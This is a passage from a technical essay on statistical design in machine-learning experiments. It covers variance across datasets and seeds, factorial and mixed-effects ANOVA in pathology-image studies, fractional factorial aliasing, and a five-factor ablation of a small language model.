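$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{d} + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{d\,n},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true lead across datasets. More seeds shrink only the second term. ResNet-18's leads of 1.00, 6.98 and 9.88 pp give a τ of about 4.5 pp, and with three datasets, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from −5.3 to 17.2 pp. Huang's 300 runs of these two networks therefore can't establish that ResNet-18 does better on image datasets in general. Reducing the standard error to 1 pp would take about 21 datasets, even with unlimited seeds.

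In the ANOVA, dividing the network mean square by the interaction mean square instead of the seed-noise mean square lowers the network's *F* from about 20,000 to 7.4, just above the 5% threshold of 6.9.

ConvNeXt-Tiny's lead over ResNet-18 is more consistent, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.8 pp. In log-odds, however, ResNet-18's lead over ViT-Tiny becomes barely significant (0.02 to 0.62), and ConvNeXt-Tiny's lead over ResNet-18 is no longer significant (−0.26 to 0.74). Three datasets are too few for a general claim. They also aren't a random sample, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of pictures.

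In their study of recipes written by language models, Baghel and colleagues compare nine settings. Six share one target network on CIFAR-10, and the other three share one on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. They call the settings a fixed set and present their interval for the average gain, 3.6 to 29.1 percentage points, only as a description of those nine.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) took a much broader sample in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*. They drew 500 convolutional architectures at random from a large design space, all with a similar number of operations, and trained each from scratch on nine datasets with the same basic recipe, apart from the number of epochs. They then compared the architectures' ranking on each dataset with their ranking on ImageNet, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

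| Dataset | Content | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 species of beetle | 0.97 |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.52 |
| MLC2008 | Coral reefs | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects and animals | 0.48 |
| Concrete | Cracked or intact concrete | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals | −0.10 |
| Natural | Types of scenery | −0.38 |
| Powerline | Power lines present or absent | −0.44 |

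The average is 0.19. Treating the eight datasets as a random sample gives a 95% interval of −0.22 to 0.60, so even its sign is uncertain. Architectures that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly on Natural and Powerline. This is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

The zero for Concrete may instead reflect how close the architectures' error rates were on that dataset. All were between 0 and 0.5%, so noise could largely determine their ranking.

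Seed noise is a less likely explanation for the other low correlations. Tuggener and colleagues trained each architecture only once per dataset, but they retrained two of them 250 times each on CIFAR-10. These two had original error rates of 11.9% and 14.5%, and their error rates after retraining hardly overlapped. The error rates of the middle half of all 500 architectures spanned about 4 percentage points, far more than those in the DARTS space. Whether architecture matters more than seed therefore depends heavily on how varied the architectures are.

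Part of the disagreement between datasets comes from the number of classes. Tuggener and colleagues replaced ImageNet with random subsets of its classes, using the subset with the closest number of classes to each target dataset. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51. For Powerline, which has two classes, the correlation rose from −0.44 to 0.29.

The training recipe may also matter here. Shallow networks did best on Natural, Powerline and CIFAR-100. Deeper ones also had higher errors on the training pictures, which rules out overfitting, but they may have been harder to train with this recipe. Tuggener and colleagues trained some networks for longer and the rankings barely changed, but they don't report tuning the learning rate for each depth. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones greatly reduced the errors on Natural and Powerline and brought the Natural ranking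 much closer to ImageNet's. For Powerline, the correlation with ImageNet rose only to about zero, because the errors had become so small that the architectures hardly differed.

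## Factorial ANOVA in the classification of pathology images

The ANOVAs so far were new calculations from published accuracies. Several groups working on medical images instead planned a factorial experiment from the start and published the ANOVA. Most of them used pathology slides, which are thin, stained sections of tissue. A scanned slide can have more than a billion pixels, so researchers usually cut it into small squares called patches. Such datasets may contain thousands of pictures from fewer than a hundred patients, which makes it easy to overestimate the number of independent observations.

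### Optimiser and learning rate on breast tissue

In *Optimization and Learning Rate Influence on Breast Cancer Image Classification* (2024), Barbosa, Moreira and colleagues trained six convolutional networks to tell benign from malignant tissue. They used two datasets, BreakHis (7,909 images from 82 patients) and Biglycan (336 images). They trained each network on each dataset with two optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. For each dataset, they analysed a two-by-two grid for the most accurate network. They call the design partial factorial, but each grid includes all four combinations.

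| Learning rate | EfficientNet on BreakHis, SGD | EfficientNet on BreakHis, Adam | ShuffleNet on Biglycan, SGD | ShuffleNet on Biglycan, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.74% | 92.48% | 60.29% | 97.06% |
| 0.0001 | 97.41% | 98.86% | 60.29% | 88.24% |

On BreakHis, Adam did 6.26 percentage points worse than SGD at the higher learning rate and 1.45 points better at the lower one. The interaction between optimiser and learning rate accounts for 55% of the variation, the learning rate for 24% and the optimiser for 21%. On Biglycan, the optimiser accounts for 96%, and the learning rate and the interaction for 1.8% each.

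Each cell has one run, so there is no estimate of seed noise. The BreakHis interaction depends heavily on the single result of 92.48%. If three cells of a two-by-two grid are equal and the fourth differs by *d*, both main effects and the interaction have a size of *d*/2, and each accounts for a third of the variation. One unlucky run can therefore look like a large interaction. The BreakHis interaction is plausible, since Adam often needs a lower learning rate than SGD, but a few more runs of that cell would have shown whether it was real.

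The Biglycan accuracies fit a test set of 68 pictures, of which ShuffleNet classified 41 correctly in both SGD runs. If the test set had the same proportions as the whole dataset, about 41 pictures would be malignant, so the network probably classified every picture as malignant. The 96% share shows that SGD failed to train ShuffleNet at these two learning rates. It doesn't show that SGD is unsuitable for Biglycan, because ResNet-50 reached 95.59% accuracy on that dataset with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, which the grid leaves out.

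Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the influence of the two factors varies between datasets. But the network changed along with the dataset, so either could explain the difference.

They also split the pictures at random, which can put pictures of the same patient in both the training and the test set. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found that splitting brain scans by picture instead of by patient raised the accuracy of two networks by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points across new splits and seeds. An equal rise in all four cells would not change the estimated effects, but nobody has checked whether the rise is equal.

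The later study *Data Augmentation and Convolutional Network Architecture Influence on Distributed Learning* (2026) uses the same design to cross augmentation with architecture on images of diseased rice plants. Its "shallow" network is MobileNetV2-100 and its "deep" network is MobileOne-S1. These networks differ in more than depth, so the architecture factor confounds depth with their other differences.

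### Five settings of a slide classifier

Hernandez, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2025) at the University of Granada used many more runs in *Understanding the Impact of Deep Learning Model Parameters*. They classified breast-tissue slides from BRACS, a set of 547, as benign, atypical or malignant. A pretrained transformer turned each patch of a slide into 768 numbers. Their network then scored the patches for each class and passed only the highest and lowest scores to a small classifier. The low scores are supposed to provide evidence against a class.

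They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of the network's predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases that the network finds. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

| Factor | Levels | Mean F1 at each level | Share of variation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers in the classifier | 1, 2, 3 | 0.638, 0.641, 0.604 | 6.4% | below 0.0001 |
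| Dropout | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.636, 0.634, 0.612 | 3.0% | below 0.0001 |
| High-scoring patches | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 0.612, 0.627, 0.638, 0.633 | 1.6% | 0.0015 |
| Low-scoring patches | 0, 5, 10, 20 | 0.620, 0.630, 0.639, 0.621 | 1.4% | 0.0039 |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.1 | 0.626, 0.629 | below 0.1% | 0.66 |
| Residual | | | 86.2% | |

(The shares don't quite add up to 100%, because the levels had unequal numbers of runs.)

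The factors have 288 combinations and the analysis includes 861 runs, but the paper doesn't report how many runs repeated a combination with a new seed. Some may differ in the dropout of the second and third layers, which Hernandez and colleagues first treated as separate factors and then left out. The ANOVA includes only main effects, so the residual contains all interactions and seed noise.

Seed noise could explain the whole residual. In *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025) trained five other slide classifiers on BRACS with ten seeds each. The area under the ROC curve (AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100) had a standard deviation between seeds of 2.0 to 7.3 points, depending on the classifier. Hernandez and colleagues' second ANOVA, on the log-odds of the AUC, had a residual standard deviation of 0.33, or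 about 4.3 points at their average AUC. But less seed noise combined with some interactions would give the same residual. For example, dropout of 0.8 might do more harm in three successive layers than in one, which this analysis can't show.

Only the two patch counts had a significant effect on AUC. Using 20 high-scoring patches instead of five raised AUC by about 2.2 points. In a third ANOVA, on training time, weight decay had a highly significant effect, but it changed the time by just 1.5 seconds in a run of about eight minutes.

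Before these analyses, Hernandez and colleagues removed runs with an AUC below 0.65 and an F1 below 0.45 as outliers. But a run's failure to train is a result of its settings, so removing the run can hide an effect. If dropout of 0.8 caused more failures than 0.2, the remaining runs would make 0.8 look better than it is. The paper doesn't report how many runs were removed at each level.

Five patches are probably too few, and a dropout rate of 0.8 too high, for many similar classifiers. But the recommendation to use 10 to 20 high-scoring patches may be specific to this network and the 87 BRACS slides used as the test set.

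Two members of the group had included interactions in an earlier experiment. In *Statistical Analysis of nnU-Net Models for Lung Nodule Segmentation* (2024), Jerónimo, Valenzuela and Rojas trained networks to outline nodules in lung CT scans. They crossed two nodule sizes, two networks, four kinds of image preparation, three learning-rate schedules and three training lengths, for a total of 144 combinations. The outcome was the Dice score, a measure of overlap between the predicted and true regions.

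Nodule size explains 46% of the variation, image preparation 29% and their interaction 18%. The choice of network explains less than 0.1%. A U-Net with residual connections beat a plain U-Net by only 0.003 on average, but the difference depended on image preparation. The residual version did better with two of the four preparation methods, worse with one and almost the same with the fourth. This crossover interaction between architecture and image preparation accounts for only 0.3% of the variation.

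### Four choices in showing a slide to a language model

General-purpose language models that accept images often serve as baselines for systems built for pathology. Earlier studies typically gave these models small, high-magnification patches one at a time and took a majority vote of their answers. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) suspected that this made the baseline too weak, much as an old training recipe had done for ResNet-50.

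They trained nothing. They varied how GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, received the slides:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Inference mode | One patch at a time with a majority vote, or all patches together |
| Patch size | 224, 512, 896 or 1,024 pixels a side |
| Magnification | 5×, 10× or 20× |
| Maximum number of patches | 10, 20 or 30 |

The 72 combinations were tested on five benchmarks with 934 questions in total. The TCGA questions are about the type of cancer, the GTEx questions about the organ, and the PANDA questions about the grade of a cancer. SlideBench and ExpertVQA contain more varied questions about slides.

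In the first phase, Weihrauch and colleagues screened all 72 combinations on only 20 slides or questions per benchmark. For each benchmark, they fitted an ANOVA with main effects and two-way interactions to the 72 accuracies, and measured effect sizes by omega squared. Because they ran each combination only once per benchmark, they took the error term, with 40 degrees of freedom, from the interactions among three or four factors, as Yates had recommended for large designs.

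Inference mode explained a large share of the variation, particularly in the classification tasks, while the number of patches explained little. Most interactions were small, but in PANDA, inference mode interacted strongly with patch size. Larger patches lowered accuracy under majority voting but not when GPT-5 saw all patches together. With 20 slides per benchmark, one answer changes plain accuracy by 5 percentage points, so many such patterns could be noise. Weihrauch and colleagues carried forward only the effect of inference mode, which was large and consistent across benchmarks.

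The second phase repeated that comparison on all 934 questions, with the patch settings of earlier studies. Showing all patches together raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 2.1 pp on SlideBench and up to 12.5 pp on ExpertVQA. One majority-vote configuration cost $221, while all 36 combinations of the other factors, with the patches shown together, cost $541. Dropping majority voting after the first comparison therefore saved a lot of money, but it left the PANDA interaction untested at full scale.

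In those 36 combinations, patch size and magnification explained most of the variation on the classification tasks other than PANDA. Their interaction explained 14% of the variation on SlideBench, 7% each on TCGA and ExpertVQA, and less than 5% on the other two. Large patches at low magnification worked best for TCGA and GTEx, but 512-pixel patches at 20× worked best for PANDA, probably because grading depends on the details of cells and glands.

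The residual accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy on GTEx but 80% on PANDA. It has 12 degrees of freedom and consists of the three-way interaction and chance, so its large share on PANDA means that the settings had little consistent effect there. Weihrauch and colleagues attribute this share to the difficulty of grading, but all 36 accuracies cover the same questions, and difficulty that is equal under all settings can't add to the variation between them.

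### Testing the chosen setting on new models and slides

For the third phase, Weihrauch and colleagues chose a compromise setting of 20 patches, 896 pixels a side, at 10×. They compared it with the older setting of 30 patches, 224 pixels a side, at 20×, showing all patches together in both cases. They also added two other models and a set of 185 slides, CPTAC, that they had not used to choose the setting.

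| Gain from the new patch setting (pp) | TCGA | GTEx | CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +15.7 | +19.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | +22.3 | +16.0 | +7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +31.9 | +15.0 | +23.4 |

The three phases are not independent tests, because the screen's 100 questions are among the 934 and the researchers chose the compromise setting from results on the same benchmarks. Qwen and Gemini were new models, but their gains on TCGA and GTEx were measured on slides that had already been used. Only CPTAC has new slides, and the evidence there is mixed. If each model's two scores are treated as independent, the published uncertainties give standard errors of roughly 4 to 5 percentage points for the three gains on CPTAC. Gemini's gain is clear, but those of GPT-5 and Qwen could be due to chance. A slide-by-slide comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

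The published gain of roughly 21 percentage points for GPT-5 on ExpertVQA from the new patch setting is probably too large. The table for this phase lists a starting score of 39.1%, the same as GPT-5's score with majority voting. Showing all patches together added 12.5 points, which would make the starting score about 51.6% and the gain roughly 9 points.

The study still gives good evidence that input settings can determine which system scores higher in a comparison. GIANT, in which GPT-5 chooses where to zoom in, had scored 32.3% on TCGA, against 15.5% for GPT-5 with patches and majority voting. With the compromise setting, GPT-5 reached 39.5% without zooming. GIANT might also improve with better settings, so this doesn't show that zooming is useless. The large effect of patch settings on TCGA and GTEx held for three models and probably extends to similar tasks, but the best levels depend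 on the task, as the PANDA results show.

### Results that share slides

Weihrauch and colleagues acknowledge that their results violate the ANOVA assumption of independence. Every configuration used the same slides, and the sets of 10 and 20 patches were subsets of the same 30. Under majority voting, they calculated the results for 10 and 20 patches from their answers for 30, so 36 of the 72 accuracies in the screen come from 12 sets of answers. They therefore used the ANOVA to rank the factors, not to test significance.

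When every combination uses the same slides, a slide that is equally hard under every setting cancels out of the comparison. But if large patches happen to suit the 20 slides in the sample, all 18 combinations with large patches will do well. The ANOVA treats these as 18 separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same slides. The resulting p-value may be reasonable for those 20 slides but is too small for a claim about slides in general.

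Even the number of slides can overstate the evidence. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, examined a test set of 24 slides with millions of pixels. Four slides contained 70% of the annotated pixels that counted towards the score. If slide *i* has weight $w_i$, the effective number of slides is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

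which was 6.2 here.

### One trained network measured many times

Training runs raise a similar problem. Suppose that someone trains architectures A and B once each and tests each network four times, with different random crops of the test pictures. These numbers are invented:

| | Four tests of one trained network | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1%, 81.3%, 81.2%, 81.2% | 81.2% |
| B | 79.9%, 80.1%, 80.0%, 80.0% | 80.0% |

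An ordinary *t* test on the eight values gives a difference of 1.2 pp with a standard error of 0.06 pp, and a p-value below 0.00001. That is strong evidence that this particular network A beats this particular network B. The tests contain no information about what a new seed would do. Now suppose that the experimenter trains each architecture three more times and averages the four tests of each network:

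| | Four trained networks | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81.2%, 79.7%, 80.6%, 79.7% | 80.3% |
| B | 80.0%, 81.0%, 79.4%, 80.4% | 80.2% |

The difference is now 0.1 pp with a standard error of 0.50 pp, and the p-value is about 0.85. Entering all 32 test results separately would also be wrong, because the calculation would count 16 independent results per architecture instead of four. This would cut the standard error to 0.22 pp if the tests of every network vary as little as those of the first two.

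The lung-nodule study may contain false repeats of this kind. Jerónimo and colleagues report 144 experiments, but their ANOVA table has 287 degrees of freedom, which implies 288 results. They don't explain where the second result for each combination came from. If it came from a new training run, the tests are sound. If it was a copy of the first, the error term should have 103 degrees of freedom instead of 247, and every *F* should be 42% of its published value. The *F* for the choice of network would fall from 4.94 to 2.06, and its p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.15. The interaction between nodule size and image preparation would still be highly significant, with an *F* of about 185.

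### Paired and mixed-effects analyses

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of networks that act in small simulated worlds, separates the sources of variation with a model that also suits slides. For *S* training runs, each tested *R* times on the same *M* slides, the variance of an architecture's mean score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{slide}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}\times\text{slide}}^2}{SM} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{SMR}.$$

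Testing the same networks again shrinks only the last term, so with one training run the first term stays at its full size.

A paired analysis uses the difference between two architectures' results on each slide. This removes the effect of anything that makes a slide equally hard for both, and the remaining variation shows how consistent the advantage is from slide to slide. The analysis still needs several training runs per architecture. *Memory or a Clock?* also pairs its networks by seed, using the same 30 seeds for both architectures. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that the same seed can affect two methods very differently, so sharing seeds doesn't remove chance from the comparison.

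A mixed-effects model accounts for all these sources of variation at once, with fixed effects for the factors of interest, such as architecture, recipe and their interaction, and random effects for training runs and slides. In a balanced experiment where only the runs are random, testing an architecture effect this way gives the same result as averaging each network's test results first, as in the second invented table. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposed such models for experiments with repeated seeds and reruns.

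*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) applies the approach to image classifiers. For each medical dataset, it crosses five random samples of the training images with five seeds. The 25 results for each method come from only five samples of training data, so the statistical model includes random effects for both samples and seeds. As a check, the study averages over the seeds and calculates an interval from the five remaining values.

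Treating a factor as a random effect doesn't make up for having too few levels of it. *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) fitted mixed models to 176 results, with the base network and the medical task among the random effects. Pretraining on radiology images raised the score by 0.016, with a standard error of 0.008. But there were only two tasks, classifying breast lesions and detecting torn knee ligaments. That is too few to generalise from, as were Huang's three datasets.

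## Testing five components with half the combinations

A full factorial experiment needs 32 configurations for five on-off components and 1,024 for ten, before any repeats. If each run takes 220 GPU-hours, as an A2 run of ResNet-50 does, these experiments take about 7,000 and 225,000 GPU-hours.

Much of this computing would go into measuring effects that are probably tiny. Of the 31 effects in a five-factor experiment, 16 are interactions among three or more factors. In *Design of Experiments for Screening*, Woods and Lewis (2015) describe the principle of effect hierarchy, which holds that main effects and two-factor interactions are more likely to matter than higher-order ones. The evidence they mention comes from physical experiments, so it may not carry over fully to neural networks. Fractional factorial designs rely on this principle. They require training only some of the combinations,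 but they cannot measure every interaction separately.

### Half of the ResNet-50 grid

The eight ResNet-50 runs by Wightman and colleagues can illustrate the cost of leaving combinations out. Suppose that they had trained only the four combinations for which $x_L x_R x_A = +1$:

| Loss | Learning rate | Repeated augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.003 | No | 78.74% |
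| Cross-entropy | 0.005 | No | 79.00% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.003 | Yes | 78.22% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.005 | Yes | 79.85% |

Each level of each factor still appears twice. But in all four runs $x_A$ equals $x_L x_R$, so the contrast for repeated augmentation is also the contrast for the interaction between loss and learning rate. The estimate is

$$\frac{78.22 + 79.85}{2} - \frac{78.74 + 79.00}{2} = 0.165\ \text{pp}.$$

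This is the sum of the two effects from the full grid, 0.35 and −0.18 pp. Repeated augmentation would seem half as useful as it is, and with a standard error of 0.10 pp its effect would no longer be significant. The other four runs would have given the difference of the two effects, 0.53 pp.

Effects that the chosen runs cannot separate are called aliases. The defining relation is a compact way to find them. For these four runs it is *I* = *LRA*, where *I* stands for a column of +1s. Any letter multiplied by itself gives *I*, because both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. Multiplying both sides by an effect gives its alias:

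$$A \cdot I = A \cdot LRA = LR.$$

Likewise, *L* = *RA* and *R* = *LA*. The defining relation of a smaller fraction contains several such products, called words, and the product of any two words is also in the relation.

A design's resolution is the number of letters in its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral:

| Resolution | Lowest-order aliases of main effects | Lowest-order aliases of two-factor interactions | Runs for ten factors |
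|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-factor interactions | Main effects | 16 |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other two-factor interactions | 32 |
| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | 128 |

The half of the ResNet-50 grid has resolution III. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* tested eight of 16 combinations in a resolution IV design. It found that adding document retrieval lowered the coding agent's score by 0.037 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the other three aids each changed it by 0.011 or less.

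An eight-run design for five factors with *D* = *AB* and *E* = *AC* has resolution III, although *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes it as resolution IV. These two choices give the words *ABD* and *ACE*, whose product is *BCDE*. The shortest word has three letters, so the resolution is III, and the main effect of *A* is aliased with the interactions *BD* and *CE*. The study's results don't depend on this, because they come from a large balanced set of pictures instead of eight runs, but someone who used the eight-run design could mistake an interaction for a main effect.

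### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied a resolution V design to a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The baseline is a transformer with eight layers and 51.5 million parameters, trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. Sengupta tested five published improvements, each of which could be on or off:

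- **G, gate:** a learned gate scales the output of each attention layer. The feed-forward layers, which correspond to the channel MLPs of a vision transformer, become narrower to pay for its parameters.
- **M, Muon:** this newer optimiser replaces AdamW for the hidden weight matrices.
- **S, extra normalisation:** additional layers rescale the token embeddings and the output of each sub-layer.
- **E, experts:** seven of the eight feed-forward layers become sets of 32 small networks. Each token passes through three of them, plus one that all tokens share.
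- **H, hybrid layers:** six of the eight attention layers become Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a summary of fixed size, like Mamba's.

The outcome is the loss on about 10.5 million tokens of text the model had not seen in training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The best configuration had a loss of about 3.68 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in 40. Lowering the loss by 0.1 raises that probability by about 10%.

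Sengupta trained the 16 configurations with *I* = *GMSEH*. The product of the five signs is +1 when an even number of switches are off, so the selection consists of the five configurations with one switch on, the ten with three on, and the one with all five on. The aliases follow from the same multiplication as before:

$$G \cdot GMSEH = MSEH, \qquad GM \cdot GMSEH = SEH.$$

Every main effect has a four-factor interaction as its alias, and every two-factor interaction has a three-factor one. Sengupta trained each configuration with two seeds, for 32 runs in total, and obtained these effects on the loss:

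| Effect | Alias | Mean | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (E) | GMSH | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| Muon (M) | GSEH | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| Hybrid layers (H) | GMSE | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| Extra normalisation (S) | GMEH | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| Gate (G) | MSEH | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
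| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | −0.0094 | −0.0090 |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | −0.0073 | −0.0063 |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | −0.0063 | −0.0041 |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | +0.0027 | +0.0033 |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | +0.0042 | −0.0018 |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | +0.0014 | −0.0021 |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | +0.0012 | −0.0005 |

The standard deviation between runs is 0.0036 nats, estimated from the differences between seeds and three further runs of the configuration with only hybrid layers. Each mean effect compares 16 runs with 16 others, so its standard error is $0.0036/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.0013. After a correction for 15 comparisons, an effect must exceed 0.0043 nats to be distinguishable from noise. Four of the five main effects and six of the ten pairwise contrasts exceed this threshold.

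The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 under both seeds. Sengupta concludes that the large gains are mostly additive, and notes that even the largest pairwise contrast, plus its margin, is below 0.02 nats, the study's threshold for practical importance. However, if the three-factor alias is negligible, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 nats in a model with ordinary attention layers but by only 0.038 in one with hybrid layers. The difference of 0.024 nats, twice the interaction, is larger than the benefit of extra normalisation.

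### The gate

When Sengupta added only the gate to the baseline, a configuration outside the 16, the loss fell by 0.019 nats, about as much as extra normalisation achieves on average. A researcher running a conventional ablation, adding one component at a time, would therefore have recommended the gate. But its average effect across the 16 configurations is +0.0018 nats, indistinguishable from zero.

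Muon seems to be part of the reason. If the alias *SEH* is negligible, the gate lowers the loss by 0.010 nats on average when AdamW trains the hidden matrices and raises it by 0.013 when Muon does. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so an experiment that measures only main effects would show almost no effect from the gate, although it takes part in one of the largest interactions. Woods and Lewis warn that such experiments depend on the assumption that only factors with large main effects have important interactions, which industrial experiments sometimes contradict.

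But Muon can't be the whole explanation, because the gate's interactions with experts and extra normalisation have the opposite sign. With all other switches off, a model with main effects and pairwise interactions predicts the following change from adding the gate under seed 0:

$$E_G - E_{GM} - E_{GS} - E_{GE} - E_{GH} = 0.0021 - 0.0108 + 0.0063 + 0.0073 - 0.0042 = +0.0007.$$

The actual change was −0.019. If the baseline is as noisy as the other configurations, the discrepancy of about 0.020 nats has a standard error of 0.005, so it is unlikely to be chance. It equals the combined contribution of the 16 higher-order interactions that this model leaves out, which could be as small as 0.0012 nats each. The main effects of experts, Muon, hybrid layers and extra normalisation are probably reliable, but predictions for configurations outside the selection can be wrong by as much as the entire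 benefit of extra normalisation.

The pairwise model predicts that removing the gate from the full model would lower the loss by about 0.003 nats, which is far too small to trust given the model's error of 0.020 elsewhere. Sengupta did not train that configuration and makes no recommendation about it.

### Why one seed hid the smaller effects

As in the ResNet-50 grid, one run per configuration leaves no degrees of freedom for noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the effects themselves. It assumes that most effects are really zero, so that a typical effect reflects only noise. Xampeny, Grima and Tort-Martorell (2017), in *Selecting significant effects in factorial designs*, set out the steps, which give the following for seed 0:

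1. Ignore the signs of the 15 effects and multiply their median by 1.5. The median is 0.0094, so the result is 0.0141.
2. Discard every effect larger than 2.5 times that result, here 0.035. Experts, Muon and hybrid layers drop out.
3. Multiply the median of the remaining effects by 1.5. The median of the other 12 is 0.0068, which gives 0.0102.

(The factor of 1.5 is there because the median size of normally distributed noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation.)

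The result, called the pseudo standard error, replaces the usual standard error. Lenth's method multiplies it by a value from the *t* distribution with a third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. With five degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.57, so an effect has to exceed 0.026 nats to stand out from noise. Only the effects of experts, Muon and hybrid layers are that large. The effect of extra normalisation, 0.019 nats, looks like noise.

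A pseudo standard error of 0.0102 implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.020 nats, almost six times the 0.0036 found by repeating runs. The method overestimated the noise because it assumes that the typical effect is mostly noise, whereas at least ten of the 15 effects here are probably real.

The first seed gave good estimates of the main effects, none of which changed by more than 0.004 nats under the second seed, but its estimate of their uncertainty was misleading.

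Simulations by Xampeny and colleagues show the same weakness. In one scenario, an eight-run experiment has seven effects, three of which are real, with sizes of 3, 6 and 9 times the noise. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, Lenth's method missed 48% of the real effects, while estimating the noise from two effects known to be zero missed 26%. But Lenth's method produced fewer false positives (0.2% against 5%), so it is better at confirming large effects than at ruling out small ones.

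### A second seed or the other half

Sengupta could have used the same 32 runs to train all 32 combinations once, with the same precision, because each effect is estimated by comparing 16 runs with 16 others in both designs. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (Chen, 2026) examines this choice for experiments in general. Halving the number of combinations doubles the runs in each, but it also doubles each combination's weight in the estimate, so the extra runs per combination do not reduce the variance by themselves.

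The full design would have had no aliases, and it would have included both the baseline and the four-component model without the gate. But Sengupta would have lost the repeats, which estimate noise without assuming that any interaction is zero. Repeating a single configuration can also provide such an estimate, as the 100 seeds of the A2 recipe did for ResNet-50. Sengupta already had five runs of the configuration with only hybrid layers. They give only a rough estimate, with four degrees of freedom, but the other 16 combinations would probably have been more informative than a second seed.

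An experimenter can train one half first, look at the results, and then train the other half if the aliases matter. In the ResNet-50 grid, the two halves gave estimates of 0.165 and 0.53 pp for the effect of repeated augmentation. The average of these estimates, 0.35 pp, is the main effect of repeated augmentation, and half their difference, −0.18 pp, is the interaction between loss and learning rate.

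### What the five switches include

Sengupta made some changes together under a single switch, so more combinations or seeds would not separate their effects. The experts raised the total number of parameters from 51.5 million to about 161 million, although only about 52 million are active for any one token. Their gain of 0.098 nats could come from routing tokens to different experts, from the extra capacity, or from both. Switching to Muon also changed the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.016. The hybrid switch also removed information about token positions from the two remaining attention layers. The experiment tested whether the gate is a better use of parameters than wider feed-forward layers, so adding a gate without narrowing those layers might still help.

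Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimiser in preliminary runs and did not tune it for each architecture. The architectures therefore shared nearly the same recipe, so the comparison has the same weakness as training ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under one recipe. Some of the measured interactions may reflect learning rates that suit certain combinations better than others. The preliminary runs also used the same validation text as the final comparison. The models are very small, so the ranking of the five changes could differ at a larger scale.

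A balanced design also does not protect against programming errors. During development, a fault in a normalisation routine let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict, so the loss became very low. Sengupta found the fault by altering later tokens and checking whether earlier predictions changed, and excluded the affected runs. Without that check, Sengupta could have attributed the improvement to whichever component triggered the fault.

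### Twelve runs for eight factors

In *Six Sigma for Neural Networks*, Kodathala (2025) used a design that was too small. The network had to distinguish frames of boxing from frames of the breaks between rounds. Kodathala varied eight factors, each with two levels: image size, colour, activation function, learning rate, rescaling, shuffling of the training data, vertical flips and horizontal flips. A full design would have had 256 combinations, but Kodathala tested only 12, following a plan called an L12 array.

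The array belongs to the Taguchi method, which the engineer Genichi Taguchi developed to improve the quality of manufactured goods. The method summarises the results for each setting with a signal-to-noise ratio meant to reward both good and consistent performance. But each setting here had only one run, and when higher results are better, the ratio for a single result *y* is just $20 \log_{10} y$, which contains no information about consistency.

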